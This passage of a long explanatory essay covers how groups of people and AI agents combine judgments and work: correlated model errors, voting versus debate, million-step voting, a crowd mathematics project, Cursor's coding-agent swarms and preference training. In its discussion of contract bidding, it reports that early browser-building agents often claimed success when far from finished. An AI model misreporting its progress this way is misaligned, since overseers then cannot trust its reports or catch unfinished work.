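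The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for voting from a model in which each voter's judgment combines a component that everyone shares with a private one. If each voter is right with probability $p$ and the judgments have a correlation of $\rho$, the error rate of an infinitely large crowd is:

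$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a standard score into a probability. For voters who are right 60% of the time and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 21%. An infinite crowd of these voters is right 79% of the time, while 101 independent voters would reach 98%.

Correlated errors also affect how large a majority a committee should require. In a medical screening programme, for example, missing a disease may do far more harm than a false alarm, so a simple majority may be the wrong rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a similar model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and shows that shared errors can change which voting threshold minimizes expected harm.

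It is hard to find voters who are both competent and independent, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the tension between the two conditions is fundamental. Doctors are competent partly because they read the same research, so when that research is misleading, they make the same mistakes. We could restore independence by looking only at cases with the same misleading research, but in those cases each doctor is probably more likely to be wrong than right, and adding doctors makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups seem infallible only because of unjustified assumptions, but they still defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

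### How similar are language models' mistakes?

If $r$ were close to zero for language models, anyone could get a very reliable answer by asking dozens of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

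Part of this agreement comes from the questions, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people would tend to pick those too. But that doesn't explain why some models agree more than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In an earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong on a test of about 12,000, often with the same wrong answer.

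The models in these studies are now old, but newer ones seem to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, made by three companies, the average error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote did little better, at 93.3%. Ten judgments from five small, much less accurate models had an error correlation of only 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent ones.

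Some of the errors that the best models share may come from mistakes in a benchmark's answer key. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger fraction of the apparent errors as models improve. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the small models. That result is less reassuring for models that miss only 8% of the items, because a few bad labels could account for a large part of their errors.

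Small and frontier models made fairly different mistakes, so adding five judgments from small models to six from frontier models doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models, because the extra votes were less accurate, though more independent. The mixed panel did best on a second dataset, where the frontier models were not much better than the small ones. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using the effective number to predict how accurate a vote will be. People may also make different mistakes from the models, but adding their votes has the same drawback if they are much less accurate.

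A panel of models can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The vote also included weaker models, so these shared errors are probably not the only reason it did worse than the best model.

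Kohli (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. Kohli then simulated nine independent models with the same individual error rates on easy, medium and hard items. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel and 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine real models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the models by accuracy or using Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

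Human errors are also correlated, but people appeared more independent than models in Kohli's study. The effective number was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators on three datasets, and between 2.2 and 2.5 for the nine models. However, the comparison favours people because the study treated the majority choice of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so a misconception shared by most of them would have counted as correct.

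Forecasting doesn't have this problem, since events show which answers were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Some of that correlation is probably unavoidable, because if nobody can predict an event, sensible forecasters will all give it a probability near 50% and miss by about the same amount. The human figures also come from other research with different questions, so the gap between models and humans could be smaller than it looks.

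Open-ended requests have no single right answer, but a group still gains little from its size if its members keep producing the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the responses were by converting each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The average similarity between responses from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means the same. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may therefore not bring real diversity.

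*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is very low. When two answers to the same request express different ideas, 20–32% of pairs still exceed a similarity of 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues used. However, the original responses exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of the metaphors about time from 15 newer models mentioned a river, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Neither paper compares the models with people answering the same requests. For anyone who wants to combine ideas, the most useful result is that changing the prompt, which takes almost no effort, made the responses measurably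 more varied.

### Does discussion beat voting?

If contributors could explain their answers instead of only voting, those with better arguments might persuade the rest. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, usually with a vote at the end.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of the benefit comes from debate and how much from voting. They ran five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven benchmarks. One copy was right 72.1% of the time on average. A vote without discussion raised this to 76.9%, but the best version of debate reached only 73.8%, and longer debates did worse.

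Most of that difference comes from one benchmark, arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and this version of debate scored 76%. On the other six, the two methods tied at about 73%. In a repeat of the experiment with a small Llama model, voting stayed about two points ahead even when arithmetic was excluded. Debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions when Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. In these results, debate usually adds little to a vote, but it doesn't always do harm.

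They also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose an agent's belief is a count of votes, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then sees five answers from agents with the same belief. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so adding them to its count makes it nine to six, which is still 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, a martingale. Individual debates can move towards the truth or away from it, but on average they leave the agent's chance of giving the right answer unchanged.

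This proof depends heavily on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. If correct arguments were more convincing than incorrect ones, the average belief would move towards the truth, so the theorem doesn't show that debate is useless in general. The measurements do support it as a description of these models, since the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. When Choi and colleagues changed the rules so that an agent never abandoned a correct answer, accuracy rose to about 83%, but this required knowing the correct answers in advance.

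The best way for a group to reach a decision may depend on the kind of question. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that requiring agents to reach a consensus improved performance on knowledge tasks by 2.8%, while voting improved it on reasoning tasks by 13.2%. Voting may help with reasoning because independent lines of reasoning can go wrong in many different ways, and voting works better when they are kept separate.

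Discussion can produce a worse answer than a group's expert would give alone, even though it should help most when one member knows much more than the others. Pappu and colleagues tested this with an exercise in which a team has crashed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival. One of four agents, the expert, received the reasoning behind NASA's official ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's. Telling the other agents who the expert was made no real difference. Human teams, however, usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to earlier research that Pappu and colleagues cite.

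The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater was little use, because the team was on the sunlit side of the Moon and spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent called these valid points, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams did worse the more they compromised, and better when their members deferred to the expert. The log-odds rule would have given the expert nearly all of the weight, but these agents gave everyone similar weight. The problem got worse as teams grew from two agents to eight. Compromising did protect teams from sabotage, since an agent told to spoil the ranking did little damage.

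Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because they are trained to be agreeable, but they didn't test this. The agents in the Moon exercise were also small, older models. Teams of stronger models fell 6.3–41.1% short of an ideal chooser who picks a correct member for every question whenever there is one. The evidence against these teams is weaker when they are compared with the best single model. They fell short of it by two percentage points or less on four of five benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 questions per benchmark. The gap was large only on a mathematics benchmark, where the teams scored 63% and the best single model scored 73.5%. When the researchers told teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but nobody usually has that information outside an experiment.

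*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that debates and expert teams both disappoint because agents without a verifier may abandon a better answer for a worse one. With a reliable verifier, a group could test every answer and keep one that passes. On the Colombian law questions, this would raise the 15 models' score from 84.3% to 98.4%, but most legal questions have no such verifier.

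## How can many partial pieces of work be assembled into a whole?

A reliable verifier helps only if some member of the group can produce a complete answer. No single engineer could design a whole airliner, so a crowd of engineers working separately would have no complete designs to test or vote on. Averaging their partial designs wouldn't help either, because the average of two good wings might not fit on any aircraft.

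Most large problems are like this, and groups solve them by assembly. Suppose that some people and AI agents want to build an online shop. They have to:

1. Split the task into parts, such as the catalogue, the prices, the checkout and the receipts.
2. Allocate each part to a contributor.
3. Check each part, for example by testing whether the checkout adds up an order correctly.
4. Fit the parts together into one program.
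5. Repair conflicts, for example if the catalogue lists prices in euros and the checkout expects dollars.

Groups usually repeat these steps, since a conflict may reveal that they first split the work badly. Voting can still help with step 3, because several contributors can do the same small part and compare results.

### Errors in a long chain

If every step of a task has to be right, even a low error rate can make a long task likely to fail. An agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $s$ steps without an error with probability $p^s$. At 99% accuracy, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, the agent could make only about one error per 1.4 million steps.

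No language model is that reliable, but Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got around the problem by voting on every step. Their system, MAKER, keeps asking copies of a model for the next step until one answer is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. To estimate how well this works, they assume that each step has only two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and that errors are independent. The winning answer is then right with the same probability as a majority that is ahead by $k$ votes, and the chance that all $s$ steps are right is:

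$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

For a million steps and 99% accuracy per vote, this gives:

| Required lead | Average votes per step | Error rate per step | Chance of a flawless million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote adds only about one vote per step but makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a lead of four is nearly always enough when a lead of three usually fails. Less accurate voters need many more votes to reach the same reliability. At 60% accuracy, they need a lead of 46, or about 230 votes per step.

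The group also has to vote often. If each agent did 1,000 steps before the group voted, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be flawless, so the group would need tens of thousands of attempts before two correct ones agreed.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests they cite, leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more.

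MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and assigned each copy one move. Each copy received the previous move, the current position and a strategy, and returned its move and the new position. The system accepted an answer once it led by three votes. It discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because such answers tended to come from copies whose reasoning had gone wrong. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

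The model made roughly one error per thousand answers, so a lead of three votes would be more than enough if the errors were independent, but they weren't entirely. One move needed 18 votes because some copies of the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. If most copies had made that mistake, the run would have failed even with a larger required lead.

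MAKER's agents also didn't have to work out how to divide the task. The prompt told them to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had been of a different disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. A short computer program could follow the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether agents can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one.

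The method therefore needs somebody to divide the task into steps so small that the right answer to each is more common than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether all important problems can be divided this way. In a preliminary experiment, they let agents vote on how to split up the multiplication of two large numbers. With enough votes, the agents got every five-digit problem right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But schools teach children how to break multiplication into steps, so this is only weak evidence that agents could divide up a problem nobody has solved before.

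### A proof checker in place of trust

The Equational Theories Project had the opposite problem. Its task was easy to divide, but nobody had most of the answers. The mathematician Terence Tao launched it in September 2024 to test a new way for many people and machines to do mathematics together. More than fifty contributors settled 22,028,942 mathematical questions in about seven months (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025, *The Equational Theories Project*).

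The questions concern magmas, which are sets with an operation, written $\diamond$, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. A magma may obey laws such as the commutative law, $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for every ordered pair, whether every magma that obeys the first law also obeys the second.

A single counterexample shows that the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law. In rock-paper-scissors, let $x \diamond y$ be the winner of $x$ and $y$, or the object itself if they are the same. The commutative law holds because the order of the two doesn't matter. But (rock $\diamond$ paper) $\diamond$ scissors is scissors, while rock $\diamond$ (paper $\diamond$ scissors) is rock, so the associative law fails.

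A brute-force computer search through every magma with up to four elements found 524 that together refuted 96.3% of the false implications. For the true implications, the project relied mainly on automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs using logical rules. About 8.2 million implications were true, but only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The rest followed from these. For example, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

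People chose the tools, supplied new techniques and worked on the cases that automated methods couldn't settle. About two dozen refutations needed special constructions, and the hardest took several months and over 4,000 lines of formal proof from several contributors. Language models did much less, though they helped write code for the project's websites and completed lines of formal proofs, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rules that settled every implication from one law. On most of the hard cases, they suggested nothing that the human participants couldn't already propose. These were publicly available models from 2024 and early 2025, so this finding is dated.

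Mathematicians usually work in groups of fewer than ten and check one another's proofs. Fifty people who mostly didn't know each other could not have checked millions of claims this way, so the project required contributors to write their proofs in Lean, a formal language with a small program, the kernel, that checks every inference. If Lean accepted a proof, it didn't matter whether a professor, an amateur or a language model had written it. Many of the informal proofs contained serious errors. One participant's neural network could predict 99.7% of the answers, but about 66,000 would have been wrong, with no way to tell which.

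Lean checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust the people who wrote them, but people still had to trust the project's organisers. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so the organisers had to review the definitions themselves. They also formalised only about 600,000 of the results in Lean and derived the rest with ordinary software that nobody had formally verified.

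Fitting the results together took little effort, because two correct proofs can't contradict each other. A contributor could work on a few implications without understanding anyone else's work, and a failed attempt did no damage. The project also tried to determine which implications hold when only finite magmas are considered. One of these implications, together with its mirror image, was still open in December 2025.

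### When good parts don't fit

Two changes to a program can each improve it and still do harm when combined. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) gives the example of a program that should apply a discount once. One agent adds the discount to the pricing module and another adds it to the checkout. Either change alone fixes the program, but with both, the customer gets the discount twice.

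Suppose each of these two changes is worth 2 points on its own, and a third agent's repair to the receipts is worth 1. The separate gains add up to 5 points, but applying all three changes together gains only 1 because the discount is applied twice. Applying only the pricing and receipt changes gains 3.

A coordinator can guarantee part of the total if it knows which parts might interact. It sorts the parts into $\kappa$ groups so that no two parts in the same group interact. Within a group, the gains simply add up. The best group has at least the average gain, so a coordinator that applies all the changes in that group keeps at least this fraction of the total:

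$$\frac{1}{\kappa}$$

Here pricing and receipts form one group and the checkout another, so $\kappa = 2$. The coordinator is guaranteed at least $1/\kappa$ of the 5 points, or 2.5, and actually keeps 3. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik prove that a refined version of this fraction is the best possible guarantee for any coordinator that only chooses among finished changes. If ten parts might all interact, each needs its own group, and the guarantee falls to a tenth of the points.

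Rejecting a change doesn't show its author what to do instead. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) studied the effect of feedback on a team of three AI agents, each planning routes for three robots on a shared floor. A verifier checked for collisions, and each agent was told about those involving its own robots. The team found collision-free routes in every run, and its routes were better than those of a single agent controlling all the robots. Without this feedback, the same team rarely avoided collisions.

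Even good feedback fails if the only improvement requires two contributors to change their parts at once. For example, if two modules exchange data in a clumsy format, changing the format in just one of them breaks the program. A coordinator that accepts only changes that help on their own would never adopt a better format.

### Software with a weaker test

Most programmers can check their code only with tests, which cover some cases and not others. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used such tests when it had large numbers of agents build a web browser from scratch. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes the browser as the work of thousands of agents running in parallel. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind it, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week, and he describes several failed attempts to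 organise them.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains why he stopped requiring every change to be error-free. One typo could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. He accepted a small, steady rate of errors instead, and suggests that an agent could clean up a copy of the code before release. The mathematicians didn't face this choice, because a broken proof could wait outside the project until somebody repaired it. Under the looser rule, the agents building the browser made up to about 1,000 changes an hour, but the browser was far from a polished product.

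Cursor later had agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. This task had a better test, a hidden set of millions of database queries with known answers. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares how the system that built the browser and a new one scored on it. After four hours, the new system answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models it used, while the old one answered between 11% and 77%. All the new system's runs eventually reached 100%.

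The two systems differed even more in how well they combined the agents' work. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 changes in its first two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, but most of this activity was probably wasted. The old system ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways, before Cursor paused it. The new one had fewer than a thousand in four hours. The old system also produced three packages for handling SQL, the database query language, because planners had unknowingly duplicated each other's work.

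A system can pass every test and still produce this kind of waste. When Claude Fable 5 did the planning, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908. The extra code would probably make the program harder to understand and repair, which a test of query results can't measure.

These results come from Cursor, which sells coding agents, and apparently from a single run of each configuration. SQLite's code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training, though they couldn't look at it during the experiment. Cursor published the code from one of the runs, but Lin writes that the company hasn't analysed it in depth.

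### Who does what?

Cursor first let its agents divide the work themselves. All of them had the same role and used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks. Only one agent could lock the file at a time, and agents often kept it locked too long or failed to unlock it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. A version without locks worked more smoothly, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

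Lin then turned to orchestrators. In his final design for the browser, a main planner divides the goal and can pass large pieces to other planners, which divide them further. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers, and sends a report to the planner that assigned it. The planners write no code, so they don't have to keep track of its details. Lin thinks this benefit matters more than the time saved by working in parallel.

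Orchestration also lets developers use expensive models only where they help most. In the SQLite experiment, GPT-5.5 cost \$10,565 as both planner and worker. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost \$1,339 and produced a result of similar quality. However, the result depends heavily on how the planners divide the task, and workers that see only their own part are unlikely to notice a bad division. The new system therefore requires planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two branches settle the same question.

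A market lets contributors' own knowledge influence who gets each task. In the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager gives it to the best bidder. An agent that has just worked on the checkout could offer to fix a bug there for less than an agent that would first have to read the code. The manager doesn't need to know in advance which agents have read the code.

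But a market works badly if bidders misjudge their own abilities. An agent that wrongly believes it can do a task may bid as low as one that can. Lin's early browser agents, for example, often reported success when far from finished. The manager therefore needs a verifier, or at least a record of each bidder's past work. Bidding is also awkward when parts interact, because the cost of building the checkout may depend on who wins the pricing module and how they build it.

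Contributors can also decide what to do next by looking at the work done so far. Biologists call this stigmergy, a term that Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites build a nest without a plan or a leader. A termite deposits a pellet of soil, and the growing pile leads others to add to it. On Wikipedia, a red link shows that an article is missing, and a "citation needed" tag shows that a claim has no source. An editor who sees one can fix the problem without speaking to the person who left it.

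Cursor's new system uses the same mechanism when an agent changes a central piece of code. The agent leaves a comment with the reason for the change. Any code that depends on the old version then fails to compile. Agents that run into the error find the comment and update their own parts, so nobody has to work out beforehand which agents need to know about the change.

Traces attract contributors to visible problems, so some places get too much attention and others too little. In the old system's SQLite run with Grok 4.5, 1,173 agents worked on the same file and caused 7,771 conflicts in it. The Equational Theories Project avoided such collisions by combining traces with a rule, enforced by software, that only one person at a time could claim a given task. Its websites showed which implications were still open, and organisers posted tasks on a shared board. Contributors claimed a task by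 leaving a comment and could give it back if they got stuck.

### The cost of coordination

If everyone in a team of $n$ people has to keep in touch with everyone else, the number of pairs is:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Five people form 10 pairs, 50 people form 1,225 and 1,000 people form 499,500. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, used this growth in the number of pairs in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding people to a late software project makes it later. New members also need training, which takes time from people who already know the work.

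Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it with each colleague. The hours left for productive work are:

$$n\left(40 - \frac{n-1}{2}\right)$$

One person has 40 productive hours and a team of ten has 355. The total peaks at 820 hours with 40 or 41 people, who spend about half their time coordinating. After that, each new member takes up more of the team's time than they contribute, and a team of 81 has no productive hours left.

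Real organisations avoid this by limiting who has to talk to whom. If everyone deals with one manager and at most seven subordinates, coordination takes at most four hours a week per person, however large the organisation becomes. Lin makes a similar point about his planners and workers, and cites the economist Ronald Coase for the claim that coordination costs grow faster than the work itself. In 1937, Coase himself asked why firms exist when people could buy each other's services. He answered that using a market has costs too, such as finding prices and negotiating contracts, and that a firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

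A hierarchy replaces many conversations with a few, but those few can become bottlenecks. In Cursor's browser project, hundreds of workers once had to wait for an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the work. Lin removed it and let the workers merge their own changes. This was faster but left the workers with more conflicts to resolve, which they handled badly, often overwriting another agent's change or giving up their own. The new system hands each conflict to a neutral agent with no work of its own at stake.

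## How are contributions merged inside one model's weights?

Cursor's agents ran into conflicts because each one changed its own copy of the code. Contributors to a single model don't have to reconcile separate files, because every contribution ends up in the same set of numbers. The largest mergers of this kind so far are language models, including those Cursor's agents ran on, which developers trained on the writing of a very large number of people.

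### How a language model combines its authors

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose that 70% of authors who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that predicts 99% and 1% is closer to the truth about Australia, but its average penalty is 1.39 because the penalty is large whenever an author writes "Sydney". The average penalty is lowest when the model's predictions match the authors' proportions, including their mistakes.

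A perfectly trained model would therefore learn a mixture of its authors:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, p_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $p_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that author $i$ would continue with $y$, and $w_i(x)$ is the probability that author $i$ is the one writing.

Each author's weight in the mixture depends on the text so far, unlike in the flat average that nearly drowned out the pharmacist's warning about the lung drug. Suppose she is one of 1,000 authors, but a passage in the style of a pharmacology paper is 9,000 times as likely to come from her as from any one of the others. Her weight for that passage is 9,000 out of 9,999, or about 90%, so the model would mostly predict what she would write. In a casual forum post, her weight might be only 0.1%. Real models only approximate this mixture, but it helps explain why the wording of a question can change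 how good the answer is.

To produce text, a program picks one token at a time from the model's probabilities. Users or developers can first sharpen these with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program uses the mixture as the model learned it and writes "Sydney" 30% of the time. At 0.5 this falls to 16%, and at 0.1 to 0.02%. Near zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which amounts to a majority vote among the authors.

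### Can a model beat the people it imitates?

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model that imitates weak chess players can play better than all of them. It assumes that every player has the same weight in every situation. At a temperature of 1, the model's average result is then the average of the players' results, so it can't beat the best of them, but at a low temperature it sometimes can.

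Suppose three players each find the best move in a difficult position half the time, and each otherwise makes a different blunder. The mixture gives the best move a probability of 50% and each blunder about 17%. At a temperature of 1, the model plays this position no better than the players, but near zero it finds the best move every time. If all three players made the same blunder 60% of the time, a low temperature would make the model make that blunder every time.

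Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a free online chess site. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games between people below a certain rating. The models received only the moves, without the rules or a view of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, a model trained on games between players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of roughly 1,500, as did one trained on players rated up to 1,300. Someone rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them, so the first model easily passes the best-member test.

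Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning, as estimated by a strong chess program, by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they make one serious mistake, and that different players make their mistakes in different positions.

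A third model, trained on players up to 1,500, did not beat those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players were too similar, and found that players in this group did vary less in their choice of moves. The other two models reached about the same level from quite different data, so it's also possible that a model this small, playing without a board, can't get much above 1,500 whatever it learns from.

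The experiment also doesn't show that the gain came from combining different people. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can get the same kind of gain from a single player who makes random mistakes, because the model's most likely move leaves the mistakes out. The games of the 1,000-rated players may have worked like many games by one decent player who sometimes makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

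A later paper by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), describes two other ways for a model to surpass the people whose writing it learned from. It can learn whom to follow on which subject, as with the pharmacist. It can also combine what they know. If one person knows who designed a bridge and another knows where that designer was born, a model trained on both people's writing might name the birthplace of the bridge's designer, which neither person could. The paper studied this with simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial set of facts, so it isn't clear how much of a real model's ability comes from it.

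### Preference training as a vote

A model that only predicts text may answer a question with another question, because people often write lists of questions. Developers therefore continue training with human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $u$ that fits these choices, usually by assuming that raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability:

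$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

The developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

The formula assumes that all raters share the same scores and differ only by chance. In practice, they may differ in values, income or expertise, and the reward model has no information about these differences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when they do, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, given unlimited data and an equal chance of every pair of answers coming up. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

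*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| | Preferred to red | Preferred to green | Preferred to blue | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Green | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |
| Blue | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |

Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first. Without green, blue would win three to two, so the result depends on an option that almost nobody wants. *Jackpot!* calls this counterintuitive, but red is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings avoids every such oddity.

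The rule also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. If the three people who like blue claim to prefer green to red, red's count falls to 40%, green's rises to 50%, and blue wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters could lie in this way to influence a model.

Comparisons also record which answer a rater prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most of these students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If 80% of students lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 points, mentioning it brings an average gain of 3.2 points, even though 80% of students prefer an answer that leaves it out.

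One remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on ratings from two groups, one asked to choose the more helpful answer and the other the less harmful one. The wide ranges showed where the two standards conflicted, even though the model had no data on which group made each choice.

This kind of training resembles a simple vote in that a specialist's judgment counts no more than a beginner's, unless the developers weight the ratings differently. But an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can write an almost unlimited number of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the model writing those answers changes as developers collect more ratings.

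### Averaging separately trained copies

Writers and raters contribute text or choices to a training run that someone else carries out. In federated learning, the contributors do the training themselves. The fifty hospitals that averaged their changes to a shared model worked this way and kept their patients' records private. Private data may become more important. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) cites a projection that by 2028 public data will no longer meet the needs of language-model training.

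Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in 2016. It repeats the hospitals' merger over many rounds, but replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the weights that contributor $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of examples they trained on, and $n$ is the total number of examples. A contributor's influence depends only on how much data they have, so a hospital with 9,000 routine records outweighs a specialist clinic with 1,000 records of a rare disease by nine to one.

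Averaging works only if all the copies start from the same weights. Two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order, and averaging their weights can then produce a network that no longer does it. Suppose two tiny networks calculate profit as income minus costs. Each has two internal units, and each unit passes on a number that the network then adds or subtracts.

| | Unit 1 passes on | Unit 1 multiplied by | Unit 2 passes on | Unit 2 multiplied by | Profit if income is 10 and costs are 4 |
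|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | income | 1 | costs | −1 | 6 |
| Network B | costs | −1 | income | 1 | 6 |
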